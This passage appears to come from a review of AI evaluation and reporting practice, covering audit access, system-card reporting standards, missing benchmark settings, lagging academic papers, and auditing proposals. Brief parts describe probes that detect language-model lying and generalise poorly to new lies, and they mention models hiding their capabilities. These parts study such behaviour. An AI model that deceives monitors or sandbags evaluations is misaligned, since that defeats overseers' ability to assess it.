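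Evaluators also need a claim precise enough to test against the records. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Anthropic's factor-of-two claim was more precise than most, but the dispute over it still depended on whether 1.97 should count as two.

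### How much access does an audit need?

Goyal and colleagues measured how far auditors can make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They used small neural networks called probes as simulated auditors, and varied how much of the audited model's internal activity each probe could access, how many of the model's responses it had, and how large it was.

They tried this on three tasks. In the first, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. In the second, it had to detect when a developer had answered a question with the model's response to a different question. In the third, it had to detect whether a language model was lying. Accuracy on the last two tasks is measured as AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

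| Task | Effect of seeing inside the model | Effect of more responses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating unequal treatment | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except for small probes |
| Detecting swapped responses | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 questions per model, but not if the probe sees only the final answers |
| Detecting lies | One internal layer raises AUC by 0.13 on average | AUC rises by 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it |

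On lie detection, 100 responses with one internal layer gave an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 responses with no internal layers. Using 3,000 responses with one layer gave 0.98. But when probes with full access and the most data were tested on kinds of lie they had not trained on, their average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra access sometimes made this worse. An auditor with deep access and a good test record could therefore still miss a new form of deception.

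These figures come from artificial conditions. The models in the first two tasks were tiny classifiers with five inputs, and better-designed probes might do more with the same resources. None of the tasks is a capability evaluation, so the measured trade-offs between access and data do not apply directly to such evaluations.

The comparison with unequal treatment is still useful because a benchmark score is also an average over a model's outputs. To repeat a score, outsiders probably need enough queries, the exact settings and money more than they need access to the model's internals. They may need internal access to find out whether a company has tampered with the responses or whether a model is hiding what it can do. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who have deep access, with a larger number of outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. The outside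 auditors could carry out most repeats of published scores if developers kept the tested versions available and someone paid for the runs.

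## How fully are evaluation methods reported, and who requires it?

Few outsiders get the access that METR had at Anthropic. Most have to judge an evaluation from a system card, a research paper or a leaderboard entry, and audits of all three have found basic details missing. If a report doesn't mention contamination checks or budget matching, readers can't tell whether the evaluators skipped these steps or just didn't report them.

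### System cards on chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Its authors developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard is a checklist of 28 questions about the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, results, comparisons with people, and conclusions. It covers only reporting quality, so a poorly designed test can do well if the developer describes it fully.

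At most 23 of the questions apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only when people grade the answers, and three only when a model does.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released between April and June 2025. A card partly met a criterion if it gave a minimum set of details, and fully met it if it also gave most or all of a longer list. Two analysts assessed most tests separately, and all three researchers then settled any disagreements. The companies could object before the assessment became final.

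Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one card, and eight were fully met by at least one. These totals combine the best reporting from all three cards, and individual tests were reported much less fully. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

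The developers could have filled some of the gaps in their reports by following one another's practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human expert scores that the other two reported.

None of the cards met the other seven criteria, such as giving an example question. Anthropic's card reported results from 33 private questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether these tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. None of the cards described elicitation in full, so readers could not judge whether a low score reflected the model's limits or a weak attempt to bring out its abilities.

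The cards also did not state what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but Reed and colleagues wanted developers to explain how results from several tests would combine to raise or lower the estimate of risk. STREAM also covers whether the developer preregistered what evidence would change its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results in advance and remain free to revise their interpretation.

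All three cards predate STREAM, so their scores are a baseline and do not show whether developers follow the standard. The scores probably also overstate how well the industry reported its tests at the time, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open about them. Some other companies had published no system card for their best model or had said too little to score. Reed and colleagues' overall impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

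### Settings missing from published scores

STREAM requires people to read each card closely. Reuel and colleagues instead combined about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations in their Evaluation Cards database and used software to check which fields were filled in. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

At least one basic setting was missing from 96.5% of these combinations. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent tests, the database also has fields for the evaluation plan and the limits on each run, but both were always empty. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its expected documentation.

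A field may be empty because the evaluators did not record the setting, did not publish it, or published it in a document that the database does not draw on. Some results came from copies of leaderboards, which usually show little more than a score. The 96.5% is therefore best read as how often someone using these sources would lack a setting needed to repeat a test.

Developers' own results had the least detail. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where the database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators' entries had 16.6% of the basic settings filled in on average, and the developers' had none. Part of this difference may be because some results were converted directly from evaluation software that logs settings automatically.

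For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. More than one organisation had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5%, the threshold Reuel and colleagues set. Chance could explain some of these differences, since the threshold ignores sampling error. Without the evaluation settings, readers cannot tell which differences have a more specific cause.

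### Academic papers and the models they test

Academic papers can also mislead by testing an old model and drawing conclusions about AI in general. *Frontier Lag*, a preregistered audit by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, measured how common this is. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, and found 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other subjects. A language model extracted details from the papers, and two people coded a sample to check the extraction.

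The audit used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the models in these papers with the best available. The index combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale, where GPT-5 scores 150. The version used in the audit covered about 165 models. Only differences between scores are meaningful. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0).

For each paper, the audit subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model tested from that of the best model available on the date of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which the audit could calculate one, or about 1.3 times the distance between those two Claude models. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication.

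The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not state when the test took place. Among papers with readable full text, only 18.4% gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. They also tried other assumptions:

| Test date used when the paper gives none | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Date of publication | 14.8 points |
| 180 days earlier | 10.5 points |
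| 365 days earlier | 3.8 points |
| Papers without a stated date left out | 3.5 points |

The last row covers only 746 papers, which may differ from the others in ways besides how they report dates. The median paper was behind the best model under every assumption, but the claim that it was more than 10 points behind depends on the 180-day rule.

Vague model names add to the uncertainty. In 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, the audit recorded GPT-3.5 or an older model as the best one tested, but only 207 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others didn't specify which version of ChatGPT they used, and the audit treated these as a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023. When it assigned versions by date instead, the median gap for the whole set fell to 9.0 points.

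The index gives each model a single number, which cannot show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Specialised models can get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain, and developers can optimise their models for the benchmarks in the index. The median gap stayed above zero when the audit switched to two other scales, one based on people's preferences between chatbot answers.

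A paper that lags behind the best available model may still report accurately on the model it tested, and the best model might have failed in the same way. The lag becomes a problem when the paper's conclusions are broader than its test. The audit estimated that 52.5% of abstracts presented their findings as being about AI or language models in general (50.2% using one human coder's labels and 58.6% using the other's). Papers with negative conclusions about AI did not lag significantly further behind than papers with positive ones, so the audit does not support the suspicion that reports of failure come mainly from older models.

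Many papers also left out model settings. Of the papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% stated in the abstract whether it was on, and 21.2% stated it somewhere in the full text. Only 1.2% of papers with full text available reported every setting that applied to their model, although this share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

Gringras and Salahshoor registered the analysis of abstracts but added the full-text analysis later, so the 18.4% and 21.2% come from outside the original plan. These figures also cover only the quarter of papers available as machine-readable files, a group with an unusually large share of medical research. The researchers disclosed the added analysis and other departures from the plan, including a switch to a cheaper model for extracting the data and several planned analyses that they did not report.

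### Company transparency and evidence for forecasts

Academic researchers produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and business practices. *Frontier Lag* cites a fall in the average score from 58 to 40 between the last two editions. The 2025 edition added new indicators and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall does not by itself show that companies became more secretive. The index also covers much more than evaluation, including training data and the effects of a model after release.

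Poor disclosure also weakens forecasts of AI progress, which often depend on combining different kinds of data. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to relate models' training compute to METR's estimates of their time horizons, but only seven of the 62 systems in the sample had figures for both.

Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Dropping the incomplete records would leave only a few older, closed systems, which are a poor basis for predicting the next generation.

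METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative findings (73.2%). These findings are not independent, because an error in METR's tasks or methods could affect them all.

Costa also compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its test. On average, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjustment could therefore mistake part of the change in the test for faster progress. The estimate is imprecise because it uses only seven systems, and its uncertainty range runs from almost no difference between the versions to about 2.6 times.

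Costa selected the systems partly because they had records useful for this analysis, so the percentages do not describe all AI models. The selection may also explain why every open system had a compute estimate. The audit covers only public evidence, and developers may have much more complete data.

### Guidance, codes and commitments

Most official guidance on evaluation methods is voluntary. NIST published the first public draft of AI 800-2, its practices for automated benchmark tests, in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. It had apparently not issued a final version by early December. The draft is for outside evaluators and technical staff at companies that build or use AI. NIST asked the public which of the draft's practices were established and which were still emerging, so it did not regard all of them as settled. NIST (2026) opened another evaluation framework, the TEVV-Athlon,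 for comment from August to October.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most direct official support for preregistration. Its glossary describes preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving experiments, and drafting the reports of results, before starting work with the model. The main text tells evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure, but it does not list registration among the steps. The guidance is for third-party evaluators and does not bind developers.

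The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is sound for the test itself), external validity (the result also holds in real conditions) and reproducibility.

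In the United States, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

These documents differ in which evaluation practices they cover:

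| Document | Force | Relevant practices |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Choosing benchmarks, running tests, analysing and reporting results, and designing scaffolds |
| International Network's guidance | Voluntary | Preregistration, held-out items, contamination, elicitation records, checks on model graders, and logs that allow a repeat |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines | Outside auditing and internal controls |
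| EU code of practice | Optional to sign, but linked to binding law | Validity and reproducibility |

The NIST draft covers AI agents as well as language models, while the Network's guidance leaves out agent tests. Evaluators following that guidance would record the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the company serving the model and whether safeguards were on. But they could still vary the settings between models, so the guidance does not generally require matched budgets.

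The EU's three terms imply some of the same practices, because a leaked test threatens internal validity and nobody can reproduce a result without knowing the settings. But a developer could meet a general requirement for validity without preregistering a plan or giving rival models equal budgets. The code's effect will depend on how much evidence regulators expect.

The White House accord could improve evaluations if auditors examine test records as well as management procedures. It should be clearer how far the standards for internal controls will cover this work when they appear in January.

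The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer or government buyer could require a developer to follow the voluntary NIST practices even if the law does not.

### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Outside auditors could check details that developers have good reason not to publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use non-public information to verify companies' safety and security claims and then publish their conclusions, as in a financial audit.

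The proposal has four assurance levels. As the level rises, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and move from mostly assessing a particular system to examining the whole organisation. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it for all frontier developers. The second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally possible.

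One of the most important proposals for capability tests is that auditors should be able to choose their own metrics and criteria. If they only confirm that a company followed its chosen method, they may approve a weak test that the company ran correctly. Auditors should also state how long their findings remain valid and under what conditions, since a change to the model or its scaffold can make a result out of date within days or weeks.

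It is difficult for auditors to be independent of a company that pays them. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body to oversee the auditors and new ways to pay them. These safeguards matter for the White House accord too, because outside auditors are not necessarily independent.

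### Why reports leave details out

Several explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Gringras and Salahshoor, for instance, mention publication delays, reporting habits and the cost of access to models, but do not try to separate their effects.

Security is a strong reason to withhold some details of tests on dangerous capabilities. A question about a particular pathogen or a description of the prompts that got the best answers could give an attacker useful information. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show the full details to an independent third party and publish that party's statement in the system card. Reed and colleagues counted a detail as reported if a card took this approach, so the standard does not penalise justified secrecy. Developers could also publish an example question with the sensitive parts removed.

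Security concerns cannot explain most of the settings missing from the Evaluation Cards database, which covers general benchmarks as well as safety tests. Disclosing the maximum output length on a mathematics test, for example, is unlikely to help an attacker.

Developers may also worry about contaminating a private test, but Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one example question is much less risky than publishing the whole test.

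**Commercial rivalry** gives developers another reason for secrecy, because good elicitation methods can be valuable to competitors. The missing compute figures in Costa's audit fit this explanation, although closed and open developers differ in many other ways. Rivalry also discourages a company from reporting a weakness, such as train-test overlap, when its competitors don't. Requiring every company to publish the same information would reduce the disadvantage of reporting it.

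Time pressure probably contributes to incomplete reporting too. According to McCaslin and colleagues, developers write system cards on tight commercial schedules, and in-house and outside teams often run the tests under intense time pressure. They cite press reports for this and don't compare how rushed and unhurried teams report their work. Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because academic papers take much longer to appear and still omit basic settings.

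Cost is a better explanation for weak tests than for missing descriptions. Human comparisons, repeated runs and access to the newest models can all be expensive. The Network acknowledges that outside evaluators may have to choose between good practices, and considers it an open question which to put first. But describing what was done takes little effort once evaluators have a record of it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that two sentences would be enough to state the exact model version, the level of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on.

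Longer forms take more work. Reuel and colleagues argue that separate checklists duplicate what developers already write in system cards, and that few people have adopted such documentation in the past. They fill in their database from existing sources to try to avoid the extra work. It would help more if evaluation software automatically saved the settings to a file and developers published that file with their scores.

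**Journal norms** may explain some of the differences in reporting between academic papers. *Frontier Lag* cites a review by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals, 50.9% of which gave the date the researchers queried the model. In *Frontier Lag*'s own sample of medical papers from a wider range of journals, 28% did. Stricter editors may be the reason, but the two studies also covered different years and used different methods.

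Medicine has several reporting guidelines for AI studies, but its papers were not consistently better reported than coding papers. They gave a test date more often (28% vs. 5%) but were less likely to report every setting that applied (1.3% vs. 2.4%). No paper on education or law reported every applicable setting. The medical guidelines mostly cover clinical trials, diagnostic tests and prediction models, and Gringras and Salahshoor found none designed for the common kind of study in which researchers give questions to an existing chatbot.

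VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item checklist for such studies. Its developers want journals to require its most important items before sending a paper for review, and they plan to repeat the audit in 2028. If reporting has improved by then, the checklist may not be the cause, since 2026 papers were already more complete than earlier ones. Comparing journals that adopt the requirement with similar journals that do not would give better evidence of its effect.
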